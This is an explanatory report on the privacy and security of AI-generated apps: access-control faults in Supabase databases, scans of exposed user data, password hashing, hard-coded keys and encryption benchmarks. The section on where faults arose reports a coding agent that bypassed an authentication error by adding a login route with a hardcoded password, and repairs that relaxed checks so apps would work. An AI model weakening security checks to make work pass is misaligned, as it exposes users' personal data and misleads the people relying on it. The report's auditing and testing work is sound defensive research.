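| Free-text notes | Keep them out of error logs | Yes, at least in common cases |
| Old log entries | Delete them after a period that suits their purpose | It can find clean-up code, but can't judge the period |

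A carer who fills the pill box needs the names of the medicines, but one who only checks that the patient is keeping to the schedule can manage with a count. A sensible design would share only the count by default and let the patient choose to share more.

The study's scoring oversimplifies backup. If the log exists only on the patient's phone, a patient who loses the phone would probably want the log back. Turning backup off would remove the risky practice from the count, but it could also lose three years of medical notes. It would be better to back up the log and exclude login tokens, temporary files and anything the app can download again. The 1,749 popular apps that defined backup rules mostly followed this pattern. Their rules typically excluded caches and data left by advertising and analytics components, and any lists of what to include covered things like user profiles and saved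 content.

### Sign-up forms and consent banners

Generated software can also collect too much by making people register when they don't need to, or by not telling them what will happen to their data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, looked for such designs in 1,080 online-shop components generated by four language models, including 72 membership sign-up forms and 72 account-creation forms. Four annotators with a background in interaction design labelled the components, and the analysis kept only labels that at least two of them agreed on.

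Among the forms that collected personal data such as email addresses, over 66% of those for membership sign-up and 51% of those for account creation had no privacy policy explaining its use. Some of these omissions may matter less than they seem to, because the models were generating single components and a real shop might link to its policy elsewhere on the page. Still, a person who pastes the form into a site could easily overlook the missing explanation.

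The annotators also found 109 instances of forced registration or sign-in. In some, a membership form that the shopper couldn't close appeared after they put something in the cart. A shop needs a delivery address, but it doesn't need the customer to become a member. This finding depends partly on the models' descriptions of their designs. The components contained no JavaScript, so the researchers asked each model what would make the form appear and what the user could do next. A finished shop might behave differently.

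Chen and colleagues compare their results with an earlier survey of about 11,000 shopping sites. Forced actions made up 15.3% of the deceptive designs in the generated components and 0.3% of those on the human-designed sites. These shares don't measure how often a generated shop forces registration compared with a human-built one. The generated sample was also full of sign-up and sign-in forms, where this kind of design is most likely to occur.

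Users may not object to what code generators produce. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) had people make shop pages with ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues report that every page made by the 20 participants contained at least one deceptive design. Only four participants expressed concern about the designs, and most found the results satisfactory.

There is much less evidence on consent banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept or reject tracking. It is easy to generate a banner that disappears when a visitor clicks "Reject", and easy to test that it does, but the visitor can't see whether the click also stops the tracking code. Cookiebot's *A Vibe-Coded Cookie Banner Isn't a Compliance Program* (2026) warns that a generated banner can work on screen without affecting the parts that regulators check. Cookiebot has an interest in this claim because it sells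 consent software, and it gives no measurements. But the mechanism is plausible, and simple to test by recording a site's network traffic before and after the click. Nobody seems to have published such a test for generated banners, or a count of how often generators add tracking code that the user didn't request.

Even a well-built test would need a standard to judge against. *From Legal Text to Tech Specs* (2025) examined how language models turn the definition of consent in California's privacy law into software changes, and reported that it was still difficult to tell whether those changes met the legal requirements.

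### How long the software keeps data

Evidence on retention is thin as well. Liao and colleagues found code for deleting data in only 566 of the 9,875 popular apps. This code most often cleared caches of data the app can rebuild, such as thumbnails. A few apps set time limits on stored records, which does more for privacy. Telegram, for example, deletes fact-check records once they expire. The rarest kind of deletion, with only two recorded cases, cleared login tokens and similar data when someone logged out or changed their credentials.

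The number of retention faults in the generated apps, meaning places where an app kept data too long or without a limit, ranged from 1 for Gemini to 8 for GPT-5.2. These figures should not be compared with the 566 from the survey of popular apps, which counted instances of clean-up code.

Models can also omit retention when the task is explicitly about the law. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) tested five models on writing GDPR compliance documents, and some left out storage limitation. The study didn't examine code, but a developer working from such a document has no retention period to implement.

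Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a new app has no old data. For the medication app, a tester could create a few dose entries, move the system's clock forward three years, let any scheduled clean-up run, and see what is still in the database. Someone would first have to decide how long the app should keep the entries.

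## Do generated applications restrict who can read personal data?

Many generated applications don't properly restrict who can read personal data. A 2026 audit of 200 deployed applications written almost entirely by AI found that 64% had faults in access control, the code that decides who may read or change which data. Scans of public websites mostly report lower shares, partly because a scanner that never logs in can reach only what is open to everyone.

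### How the browser reaches the database

In a traditional web application, the browser sends a request to a program on a server, which checks who is asking and then fetches the data from the database. Many generated applications leave that program out. They keep their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases, and the page in the visitor's browser queries the database directly. Lovable connects to Supabase more often than to any other backend, according to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026).

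Each query carries a key that identifies the project. The page can't work without the key, so every visitor receives it and can find it in the page's source code. The key isn't secret, because Supabase designed it for use in browsers and phone apps, as Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*. When someone logs in, the browser adds a token that tells the database which user is asking. But a visitor can skip the login page, write a query by hand and send it with the public key alone.

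The database therefore has to check access itself, using row-level security, which applies to every query, whoever wrote it. A developer can also deny a whole class of users access to a table. But until recently, Supabase granted the permissions for new tables automatically, so in many apps only the row-level rules could stop someone with the public key from accessing the data.

### Three versions of the medication table

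Suppose the medication app keeps its log in a table called `dose_log`, and two patients have each made an entry.

| id | patient_id | medicine | note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Ana | Sertraline | Felt dizzy after lunch |
| 18 | Ben | Metformin | Forgot, took it late |

In the first version, the generator creates the table but never turns on row-level security. *6 Supabase RLS Misconfigs in 90% of Vibe-Coded Apps*, by Bytewise, an agency that audits such apps, lists this as one of six failures the agency keeps finding.

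```
create table dose_log ( ... );
```

In the second version, the generator switches row-level security on but writes a rule whose condition is always true:

```
alter table dose_log enable row level security;
create policy "read log" on dose_log
  for select using (true);
```

The third version compares each record with the person asking. Here `auth.uid()` stands for the identity of the logged-in user:

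```
alter table dose_log enable row level security;
create policy "read own log" on dose_log
  for select using (auth.uid() = patient_id);
```

The next table lists the entries that the database returns in each version.

| Who asks, and how | No rule | Always true | Matches the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana opens the log in the app | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Ben opens the log in the app | 18 | 18 | 18 |
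| Ben logs in and asks the database for every entry | 17, 18 | 17, 18 | 18 |
| A stranger with the public key asks for every entry | 17, 18 | 17, 18 | None |

A functional test with one account covers only the first row of this table, so it passes in all three versions. Adding a second account doesn't help if the tester only uses the app's screens. When Ana opens the log, the page requests only entries where `patient_id` is Ana, and when Ben opens it, the page requests only his. The browser sends this filter as part of the query, and anyone can send the query without it, so the filter doesn't control access. The tester has to copy the request and change it, as in the two-account test described earlier.

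A fourth possibility is that the generator turns on row-level security but writes no rules. The database then returns nothing to anyone, so Ana sees an empty screen. People notice at once because the app doesn't work. The quickest fix is to add a rule that is always true, which brings Ana's entries back but also opens the table to everyone else.

The always-true rule can also be limited to logged-in users. A stranger with only the public key then gets no entries, but Ben still gets Ana's. If anyone can register for the app, this protects very little, because a stranger can create an account in a minute. A scanner that never logs in would still count the table as closed.

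### Adding the carer

The third version keeps out carers as well as strangers, so the app needs another rule before Ana's carer can read the weekly summary. Extending the rule on `dose_log` to let an invited carer read Ana's entries would also let the carer read her notes, because row-level security controls which rows a person can read, not which columns. *Does your public profiles table hand out everyone's email?* (Abbi Labs, 2026) explains this limit using a table of profiles that an app makes public so that it can display usernames. Even if the page requests only the username, a visitor can request every other field in the same rows, such as the email address or phone number.

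A safer design puts the summary in a separate table whose access rule lets a carer read a summary only if a third table, `carer_link`, connects that carer to the patient. The notes stay in `dose_log`, which only the patient can read.

The app now also has to control who can add rows to `carer_link`. If any user can add a row, Ben can register as Ana's carer and read the summaries, even though the rule on the summary table is correct. A fault that lets people write data can therefore also let them read data they shouldn't. Symbiotic Security scanned 1,072 sites and found 14 that let visitors insert records without logging in.

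### An audit of 200 applications

*Vibe-coded* projects are rarely labeled as such, so the audit *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* searched GitHub for traces left by two tools, Lovable and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The search returned 74,800 code repositories. The researchers removed tutorials and very small or very large projects, then kept only those in which AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code bore signs of AI authorship. Of the 9,041 remaining applications, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of these were live on the internet. The researchers audited 200 of these live applications, chosen at random.

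Four AI auditors, one for each pairing of two coding agents with two sets of security instructions, read each application. They produced 11,150 reports, and merging the duplicates left 2,125 candidate faults. Another agent traced how an attacker could reach each one and sent harmless test requests to the live site, which reduced the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then examined every remaining candidate and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

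Researchers found at least one fault in 182 of the 200 applications (91%). Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 faults in 128 applications. They rated 268 of these faults (79%) critical or high in severity, compared with 66% of all faults. One live application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information because of broken access control.

Of the 339 access-control faults, 261 were in server-side code and 77 were in code that runs in the browser. A check that runs only in the browser has the same weakness as the filter on Ana's log, because visitors control what their browsers send.

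The auditing method seems to miss little. Two security researchers who hadn't helped to design it reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing its results, and they found no faults that it had missed. Claude Code reviewed applications that it had written itself, and one of the researchers works at Microsoft, which owns a competing tool, GitHub Copilot. Both concerns are less serious because people reviewed every fault.

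The 64% covers all broken access control, including faults that let a visitor change records or use an administrator's functions, so it is not the share of applications that exposed personal data. The researchers counted login faults separately, in 103 applications, and these can also expose records. The sample contains only open-source projects, and a company's private software may get more review before release.

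The researchers did not audit human-written applications for comparison. They cite figures from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common faults in web software, showing broken access control in 3.74% of applications. They warn against a direct comparison because OWASP's data cover a different population and were gathered by different methods. An audit as thorough as the researchers' would presumably find many faults in human-written software too.

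### Where in development the faults arose

The researchers also read each fault's code, comments and commit history to work out what caused it. They sorted the causes into eight failure modes across four stages of development. This table totals their counts by stage for all types of fault.

| Stage | How the fault arose | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The design suited a demonstration (174), or the instructions were themselves insecure (9) | 183 | 15% |
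| Implementation | The code missed a security rule that nobody had stated (658), or relied on an invented technical fact (13) | 671 | 57% |
| Iteration | A new protection didn't reach all the code that needed it (110), or a repair weakened a check (100) | 210 | 18% |
| Deployment | The agent left a step to the user (72), or nobody returned to a postponed task (50) | 122 | 10% |

The 658 faults in the second row most resemble the missing rule on `dose_log`. Someone who requests a medication app specifies that patients can read their logs, but doesn't specify that other patients can't. The researchers found this kind of omission most often in access control and injection, where an attacker gets the software to run text as code.

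Faults from the later stages are harder to foresee from the original request. In one application, the agent added a key check to a new group of routes but left 11 older routes without it. In another, an agent couldn't resolve an authentication error from Supabase, so it added a second login route with a hardcoded username and password. Repairs that got an app working by relaxing a check mostly led to broken access control. An always-true rule in the medication app would be a similar repair, since it would get rid of the empty screen.

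One login route contained a reminder to add password verification once the user table had a password field. Nobody added it, so the live application let in anyone who typed a registered email address. A patient who logged in with the right password would not have noticed the flaw.

The division between stages is approximate. Most of the original conversations between users and agents were unavailable, so the researchers could identify an insecure instruction only if it survived in the project's files or comments. Some faults classified under implementation may therefore have come from a user's request.

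### Databases open to strangers

In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for the app builder Replit, did an early scan of 1,645 deployed apps made with Lovable, a competitor, and found the same fault in 170 of them. The fault let practically anyone read information about an app's users, including names, email addresses and financial details (Backiee, *Bad Vibes Code*). *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025), by Superblocks, another competitor, traces the fault to missing or insufficient row-level rules, as in the first two versions of the medication table. In May 2025 the fault entered CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as CVE-2025-48757. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10.

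Lovable later introduced a security scanner. Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had a row-level rule, not whether the rule was correct. The second version of `dose_log` would pass such a check.

The security company UpGuard published a much larger scan in September 2026. Its researchers collected about 300,000 web domains that appeared to use Supabase and used the public key in each site's code to request a table called `users` from the database. If no such table existed, the database sometimes returned the name of another one, which the researchers could then try. They found 16,326 databases with a readable table. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* reports that 9,104 of them held personal data.

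In most cases, UpGuard's researchers inferred what the tables contained from the field names, without downloading all the data, so an empty table with an `email` column could count as containing personal data. They examined several databases more closely. Antipov describes one from an adult-content service, whose 65,467 user records included names, dates of birth and details from identity documents, and one from a car park operator, with over 100,000 customers' phone numbers, number plates and visits. A database connected to an African country's consular service exposed details of 25,000 people, including where they were staying temporarily.

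The scan could also miss open databases. If the medication app's only open table were `dose_log`, a request for `users` would find it only if the database happened to suggest the name.

In November 2026, Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, published a scan of Lovable projects with the newspaper Handelsblatt. The firm found 159,041 projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that stored data in Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who had only opened the page and hadn't logged in. In 7,403 of those projects, the records included email addresses.

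Crissy Field's researchers then sent more read-only requests with the same keys. According to KIberblick, they found more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages from one forum, over 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that a company had sent to its customers. They counted only what they retrieved, so the full databases may hold more.

### Apps published without a login

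An app builder's hosting settings can also expose personal data, even when the database rules are correct. These settings determine whether a new app is visible only to its creator, to invited people or to the whole internet. Someone who builds a staff rota for their own use may not think to add a login. The missing login is harmless while the page is private, but if the page is public, anyone can read the rota.

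In May 2026 the cybersecurity firm RedAccess reported that many AI-generated apps appeared to expose sensitive data. It found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other web assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Accounts differ on what a second figure, of about 5,000, refers to. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) says that about 5,000 of the assets contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026), which draws on WIRED's reporting, says that more than 5,000 apps had essentially no authentication. Machine Herald (2026) gives both versions and adds that roughly 2,000 of the apps revealed private information on inspection. One exposed a hospital's work assignments, with personal details of its doctors.

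Claroc reported a similar problem with apps made with xAI's Grok Build. More than 35,000 of them opened without a sign-in, and many contained customer data. Cyberdine Systems' *Grok Build* attributes this to the sharing setting, which can open an app to anyone who has the link.

The two kinds of exposure need different fixes. For the staff rota, changing the hosting setting to private may be enough. The medication app has to be reachable from the internet because patients and carers use it from home, so its privacy depends on the rules in the database. Restricting the app's page to invited people would make the public key harder for outsiders to find, but Ben would still have it, and a database rule that is always true would still let him read Ana's notes.

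A missing access rule on `dose_log` is an error in the generated code. If the rota is public because of a hosting setting, the same code could have been adequate on another service. Someone comparing AI models should count only the first kind of problem, but the people whose data is exposed have reason to care about both.

### What the percentages measure

This table gives each scan's result and the population the investigators started from. The percentages shouldn't be ranked against each other because the populations and tests differ.

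| Investigator | What they examined | What they found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, 2025 | 1,645 Lovable apps | 170 exposed user data | 10% |
| RedAccess, May 2026 | About 380,000 public assets from four platforms | About 5,000 with sensitive corporate data or no authentication | 1.3% |
| | | About 2,000 that revealed private information | 0.5% |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 domains that appeared to use Supabase | 16,326 readable databases | 5.4% |
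| | | 9,104 that seemed to hold personal data | 3.0% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 24,664 sent records without a login | 71% |
| | | 7,403 sent email addresses | 21% |
| Claroc, November 2026 | Grok Build apps, total unknown | More than 35,000 opened without a sign-in | Unknown |

The 71% is the least informative figure in the table, because a shop has to send its product list to visitors who haven't logged in, and a blog has to send its posts. Crissy Field cautions that some of the email addresses are public contact addresses or test data, and does not present the 7,403 sites as confirmed cases. Claroc's count needs the same caution, because many websites are supposed to open without a sign-in. Passport numbers and private chats should not be public, but nobody has published the share of sites that exposed data of that kind.

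The percentage depends heavily on the denominator. Crissy Field's 7,403 sites are 30% of those that sent any records, 21% of those that used Supabase and 4.7% of all the Lovable projects in the archive. The 4.7% understates the risk because it counts untested projects as safe. Symbiotic Security's scan has the same problem. It found readable tables on 39 sites, which is 3.6% of all the sites it scanned but 13% of the 308 where it saw a Supabase key.

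In a smaller study that KIberblick also covers, Christopher Helm looked at 670 German websites in May 2026 and found almost half of the Supabase databases open, a much higher rate. The sample was small, but some other figures are even less reliable. Bytewise cites a scan of 50 AI-generated apps in which 89% had a fully exposed table, which can't be exact because 89% of 50 is 44.5 apps.

It is also unclear how many of the sites in some scans were AI-built. Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that UpGuard's researchers blame apps from AI coding agents. But the researchers selected sites that used Supabase, and people were writing Supabase apps by hand before vibe coding existed. Knight (2026) reports in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* that AI agents now create 60% of Supabase's new databases, so many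 of the 16,326 exposed databases probably came from agents. That figure covers only new databases, though, and doesn't show whether agents created the exposed ones. RedAccess's count includes assets on Netlify, which also hosts many sites that people wrote themselves. The evidence that AI built the sites is better for Palmer's and Crissy Field's samples, which consisted of Lovable projects.

RedAccess, UpGuard and Crissy Field all sell security products or services, and Palmer worked for one of Lovable's rivals. This gives them a reason to look for large numbers, and perhaps to choose whichever of two denominators gives the higher rate. That incentive doesn't disprove the open databases they reported, and several of the investigators checked individual cases or published caveats that weakened their own headlines. The academic audit is better evidence of how often the code is at fault, because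 its researchers sampled at random and tested each fault.

Its 64% is much higher than UpGuard's 5.4%, probably mostly because the two methods could detect different faults. UpGuard requested one or two tables from each database without logging in. The auditors read all the code, so they could also find faults that only a logged-in user can exploit, such as one that lets Ben read Ana's notes, and faults in apps that don't use Supabase.

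### Who is responsible for the missing rule?

Lovable disputes the CVE entry on the grounds that "each individual customer of the Lovable platform accepts a responsibility" for protecting their app's data, according to the catalogue text reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). Lovable also tells users in its documentation to make sure that an app meets the security requirements of its intended use. When Handelsblatt presented the company with the November findings, Lovable described the problem as industry-wide.

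Base44's parent company, Wix, made a similar argument about RedAccess's findings. Blake Brodie, its head of public relations, said that Base44 gives users access controls and visibility settings, and that turning them off is a deliberate action. Askhoma's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* quotes Brodie as calling public access "a user configuration choice, not a platform vulnerability". Brodie also said that anyone can easily fabricate an app that seems to contain real data, and that RedAccess had supplied no verified example. RedAccess says it did provide examples.

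The platforms' position has some merit. Only the customer knows what an app is for, and the always-true rule that is disastrous on `dose_log` would be correct on a table of clinic opening hours. European law also places most of the duty on the customer, as the controller. If strangers could read the medication log, the clinic might have to notify the authorities within 72 hours of finding out.

But the argument assumes that customers make choices that many of them never see. In a customer story about Lovable, Supabase writes that people who build on the platform "never ask for a database". They describe an idea, and Lovable decides what the app needs, sets up the project and builds the tables. The nurse who asked for a medication app didn't decide to leave row-level security off, and may not know that the app has a database. The setting also isn't easy for a beginner to check. Supabase (2026)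 acknowledges that row-level security "can be complex for developers new to the pattern".

The researchers who audited the 200 applications call this *responsibility misalignment*. The agent does most of the design and writes most of the code, but the user, who often lacks the expertise, is left to review its security. The nurse can say that Ben must not read Ana's notes, but the platform is much better placed to turn that into a rule and test it.

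The dispute over hosting settings depends partly on whether the apps started out public or private. Base44's description is fair if an app started out private and its owner published it, but it is hard to call the result a deliberate choice if the app started out public and the owner never changed the setting. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), an incident entry about the RedAccess findings, puts part of the blame on the tools' default settings, but the entry is AI-generated and doesn't establish which apps started out public. Supabase has since tightened its defaults for new tables, although existing tables keep their old permissions.

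A platform has less excuse for an app's faults when it has promoted the app. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* describes an app on Lovable for creating exam questions and managing grades. Its generated access check blocked legitimate users and let in people who hadn't logged in, who could then read student accounts, alter grades and delete accounts. The exposed data covered about 18,000 users and included 870 records with full personal details. Khan, the researcher who found the fault, said that Lovable had closed the first report without acting on it, and argued that a platform should answer for the apps it both generates and promotes.

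## Do code generators store and transmit personal data securely?

Code generators usually choose a sound way to store passwords when the request is plainly about passwords, but they often write secret keys straight into the code. Tests of encryption have produced widely different results, and few researchers have checked whether generated software keeps personal data out of its logs. Access rules can't make up for these faults because they only govern requests to the database, so they don't protect a patient's notes in a stolen backup, on an open Wi-Fi network or in an error log.

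### What each protection prevents

| Protection | What can happen to the medication app without it |
|---|---|
| Salted, slow password hashing | Someone who copies the user table can work out patients' passwords, which many people reuse for email or banking |
| Encryption in transit | Someone on the same network can read the notes as the phone sends them |
| Encryption at rest | A lost disk or stolen backup reveals every patient's log |
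| Keys kept out of the code | Anyone who sees the code can open the database or pose as another user |
| Logs free of personal data | Developers and outside monitoring services can read notes meant only for the patient |

Instead of storing a password itself, an app can store its hash, a string that the app can recompute at each login but can't reverse. An attacker who copies the hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches. To make this harder, the app adds a salt, a random string that differs for each user, to the password before hashing it. Without salts, two users with the same password have the same hash, and the attacker can test each guess against every account at once.

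The hash function should also be slow. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lowercase letters (26⁸). An attacker who can make 10 billion guesses a second can try them all in 21 seconds, while one who can make 10,000 a second needs about eight months. Password-hashing functions such as bcrypt, scrypt, Argon2 and PBKDF2 are designed to be slow. SHA-256 is fast, which suits checking files but not storing passwords.

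*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* includes an example from GPT-4.1 that gets one of these two things right. In simplified code, it resembles the first line below:

```
stored = sha256(salt + password)   // salted, but fast
stored = argon2(password)          // slow, and adds its own salt
```

Patients can log in with either version, so both pass a functional test. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) classifies the GPT-4.1 code as using a risky cryptographic method.

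### Pass rates by type of flaw

The most detailed figures come from *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 307 programming tasks. Each task pairs a plain-language description with about six functional tests and six security tests. The researchers ran each generated program in an isolated container. Another AI model then read the code, its output and a record of which lines ran, and decided whether the program resisted each attack.

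This table gives the share of security tests that the programs passed, averaged over ten models.

| Flaw tested | Python | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing sensitive data unencrypted | 65.9% | 53.8% | 62.6% |
| Sending sensitive data unencrypted | 54.1% | 33.9% | 43.5% |
| Not checking the other computer's certificate | 35.5% | 29.5% | 25.9% |
| Using a broken or risky cryptographic method | 31.4% | 38.7% | 27.0% |
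| Hashing without a salt | 37.5% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Writing passwords or keys into the code | 45.0% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Protecting login details poorly | 75.0% | 55.6% | 91.7% |

A certificate proves a computer's identity. An app that doesn't check it may encrypt a patient's notes correctly but send them to a computer impersonating the intended recipient.

The pass rates are low, but less precise than the decimals suggest. Some rows may rest on very few tests. For instance, the figures for hashing without a salt could have come from just four tests on each of ten models. The breakdown by flaw also doesn't separate strong models from weak ones, though the ten range from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

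The AI judge is another source of error. People checked 307 of its verdicts and disagreed with 36, but the published breakdown of those checks covers only flaws that aren't in the table, such as poor input validation. The judge is also instructed to fail a program that lacks a security control, even if the attack doesn't succeed.

### Passwords

In experiments on password storage that predate today's code generators, Naiakshina and colleagues found that human developers and freelancers also often failed to protect passwords when they weren't asked to.

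Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared code from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, with Stack Overflow answers for the same tasks. All of the models' password-hashing samples used a strong function, compared with one of the six human answers (17%). The human sample is small, and some forum answers predate current advice. The task also asked for password hashing by name, so it didn't test whether a model would protect passwords unprompted.

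Login code is a more realistic test, since someone who asks for a login page may never mention hashing. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh et al., 2026) compared login code from Google Antigravity, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Nearly all the versions used a strong hashing function, but one used SHA. The study is about repeated prompting, so some of the versions with strong hashing may have followed a request for better security.

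Few of those programs generated a salt explicitly. This isn't a fault in code that uses a library such as Argon2's, which normally adds the salt itself. A scanner that searched for the word "salt" could therefore reject good code.

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven older tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, on 81 Python prompts. Eight prompts involved storing login details, and all eight asked for hashing, so they have the same limitation as Rashidi's task. All seven tools wrote vulnerable code, but that result covers 12 types of flaw and doesn't show how well the tools stored passwords.

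### Keys and passwords in the code

When Ana logs in to the medication app, the server can give her browser a token that identifies her and carries a signature made with a secret key. The server accepts any token with a valid signature, so someone who knows the key can make a token that identifies them as an administrator, and even a correctly written access rule won't stop them. The secret key is different from Supabase's public key, which every visitor is supposed to have.

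*Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, found many such secrets in generated code. Khan asked GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to each write the server side of five kinds of application five times, which produced 75 programs. The prompts described only what the application should do. One asked for a system in which users register with an email address and password and then log in.

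Two static analysis tools flagged 61 of the 75 programs. After removing false alarms by hand, Khan counted 107 faults, 40 of which were hard-coded credentials (passwords or keys written directly into the code). Some programs signed their tokens with the key "secret_key", which an attacker could guess without seeing the code.

Practically all of the 40 hard-coded credential faults came from the 15 programs written for one task, a document system with administrators, editors and viewers, where they made up over three quarters of the 52 faults. This is probably because such a system needs a first administrator, and the prompt didn't say how to create one. The models put the account in the startup code, with passwords such as "secret". The medication app also needs a first administrator, so a generator could easily make the same mistake there.

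Rashidi's data suggest that models can handle secrets correctly but sometimes fail to when the task is about something else. When the task was to load a secret key into an app, every model sample read the key from outside the code. In tasks about something else, such as logging in through another service, 36% of the samples that Rashidi checked for a hard-coded secret contained one. None of the human answers did, though forum answers are often fragments that leave out the configuration.

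Some of these secrets are placeholders. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* counts the database password "your_mysql_password" as a hard-coded credential, although it isn't a working password. A placeholder becomes a risk when someone replaces it with the real password and uploads the file to a public repository. Khan cites a report by the security company GitGuardian, which found leaked secrets 40% more often in repositories that used GitHub Copilot. That comparison doesn't prove that Copilot caused the leaks, because the developers who use it may differ in other ways.

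### Encryption

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, reports much better results on cryptography than Patir and colleagues do. For its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), updated in October 2025, Veracode gave over 100 models 80 short tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. In each task, the model had to complete one function, which it could do safely or unsafely, and Veracode's own scanner checked the result. The models chose a safe method 86% of the time on the 20 cryptography tasks, while the pass rate for the same type of flaw in the *DUALGAUGE* tests was between 27% and 39%.

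Much of the gap probably comes from differences in task difficulty. Filling in a few lines with a standard algorithm is easier than writing a whole program from a description and having it tested against several attacks. Veracode also left models out of the breakdown if less than half of their code compiled. Neither figure is a good estimate for the medication app, which would need both a safe algorithm and code that applies it to the right data.

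More specialised cryptographic code may not run at all. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) covers 240 samples from DeepSeek Coder, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Rust, a language with strict rules about how programs use memory. Only 56 of the samples (23%) compiled, and the other 184 could not encrypt any data without being fixed first.

Encryption in transit depends on the hosting as well as the code. Many hosting services automatically encrypt the connection between the browser and the app, so that connection can be secure even if the generated code does nothing to encrypt it. The code matters more when the app contacts other services, such as one that emails reminders to patients.

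Whole-disk encryption at rest prevents a thief who steals the disk from reading it, but the database still decrypts the data for every query that its rules allow. With the always-true rule on `dose_log`, Ben could read Ana's notes. Encrypting the notes separately protects them better, as long as the key isn't in the same code or backup.

Encryption doesn't make it lawful to collect data that the app doesn't need, such as a blood type. Veracode's researchers suggest that models do well on cryptography because the safe algorithm is the right choice whatever the program is for. Whether to collect a blood type does depend on the program's purpose, so a high score on encryption is poor evidence that a generator will make that decision well.

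### Logs and error messages

Programs write logs to help developers diagnose errors. A generated error handler might record the whole request that caused an error, which in the medication app could include the patient's password and the note "Felt dizzy after lunch". The log may then go to an outside monitoring company, and it may remain after the patient deletes their account.

The main evidence is the Android study described earlier, in which every generator wrote some apps that logged sensitive data. *DUALGAUGE* covers 90 types of flaw, but logging sensitive data isn't one of them.

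Models passed only 12% of Veracode's "log injection" tests in 2025. These tests check whether an attacker can forge log entries by entering special characters in a form. They don't measure how often generated code logs personal data, because a program can remove those characters, pass the test and still log every patient's notes.

A direct test would take little work. The tester could save a note containing an unusual phrase, cause a few errors and search the logs for that phrase.

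Error messages can also reveal personal data to outsiders. Khan found registration pages that showed "Email already registered" when someone entered an existing user's address. This may be a minor leak on a shopping site, but on the medication app, an employer could enter an employee's address and learn that the employee is probably taking medication. A safer page shows the same message for every address and sends any further details by email.

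### Have newer models improved?

The pass rate for cryptography in Veracode's tests has barely changed. It was 86% in the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (Veracode, 2026), which added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 among other models, and about 87% by summer, according to *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026). Over the same period, the share of code that compiled rose to nearly 100%, while the overall pass rate across all four types of flaw stayed at 55–56%.

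These averages include models from earlier years, so they would move slowly even if the latest models were much better. But the best individual scores haven't risen either. GPT-5 Mini passed 72% of the security tasks in October 2025, and GPT-5.5, the leader in summer 2026, passed 68%. Both scores cover all the security tasks, not just cryptography. Apart from security, Veracode checks only that the code compiles, so its results can't show whether security has kept up with functional correctness.

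Patir and colleagues measured both. The next table shows the share of Python tasks on which each system passed every test of a given kind.

| System | Functional tests | Security tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.3% | 23.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5 | 38.6% | 34.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.4 in the coding agent Codex | 46.7% | 50.7% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 20.2% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.9% | 24.0% | 10.2% |
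| Claude Opus 4.7 in the coding agent Claude Code | 21.7% | 19.4% | 4.9% |

The code from OpenAI's models improved faster in security than in function. About 28% of GPT-4.1's working programs also passed the security tests, compared with 52% for GPT-5.4 in Codex. Codex accounts for some of this gain, since GPT-5.4 passed both the functional and security tests on only 9.5% of tasks in another agent, OpenHands. Anthropic's models improved less, and Claude Code did worse than its underlying model did alone.

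The low functional scores partly reflect how the benchmark works. In 14 of the 15 functional failures the researchers examined, the program calculated correctly but gave its output in the wrong form, often because the description hadn't specified the form. The table also combines all 90 types of flaw, so it can't show whether password storage or encryption in particular improved.

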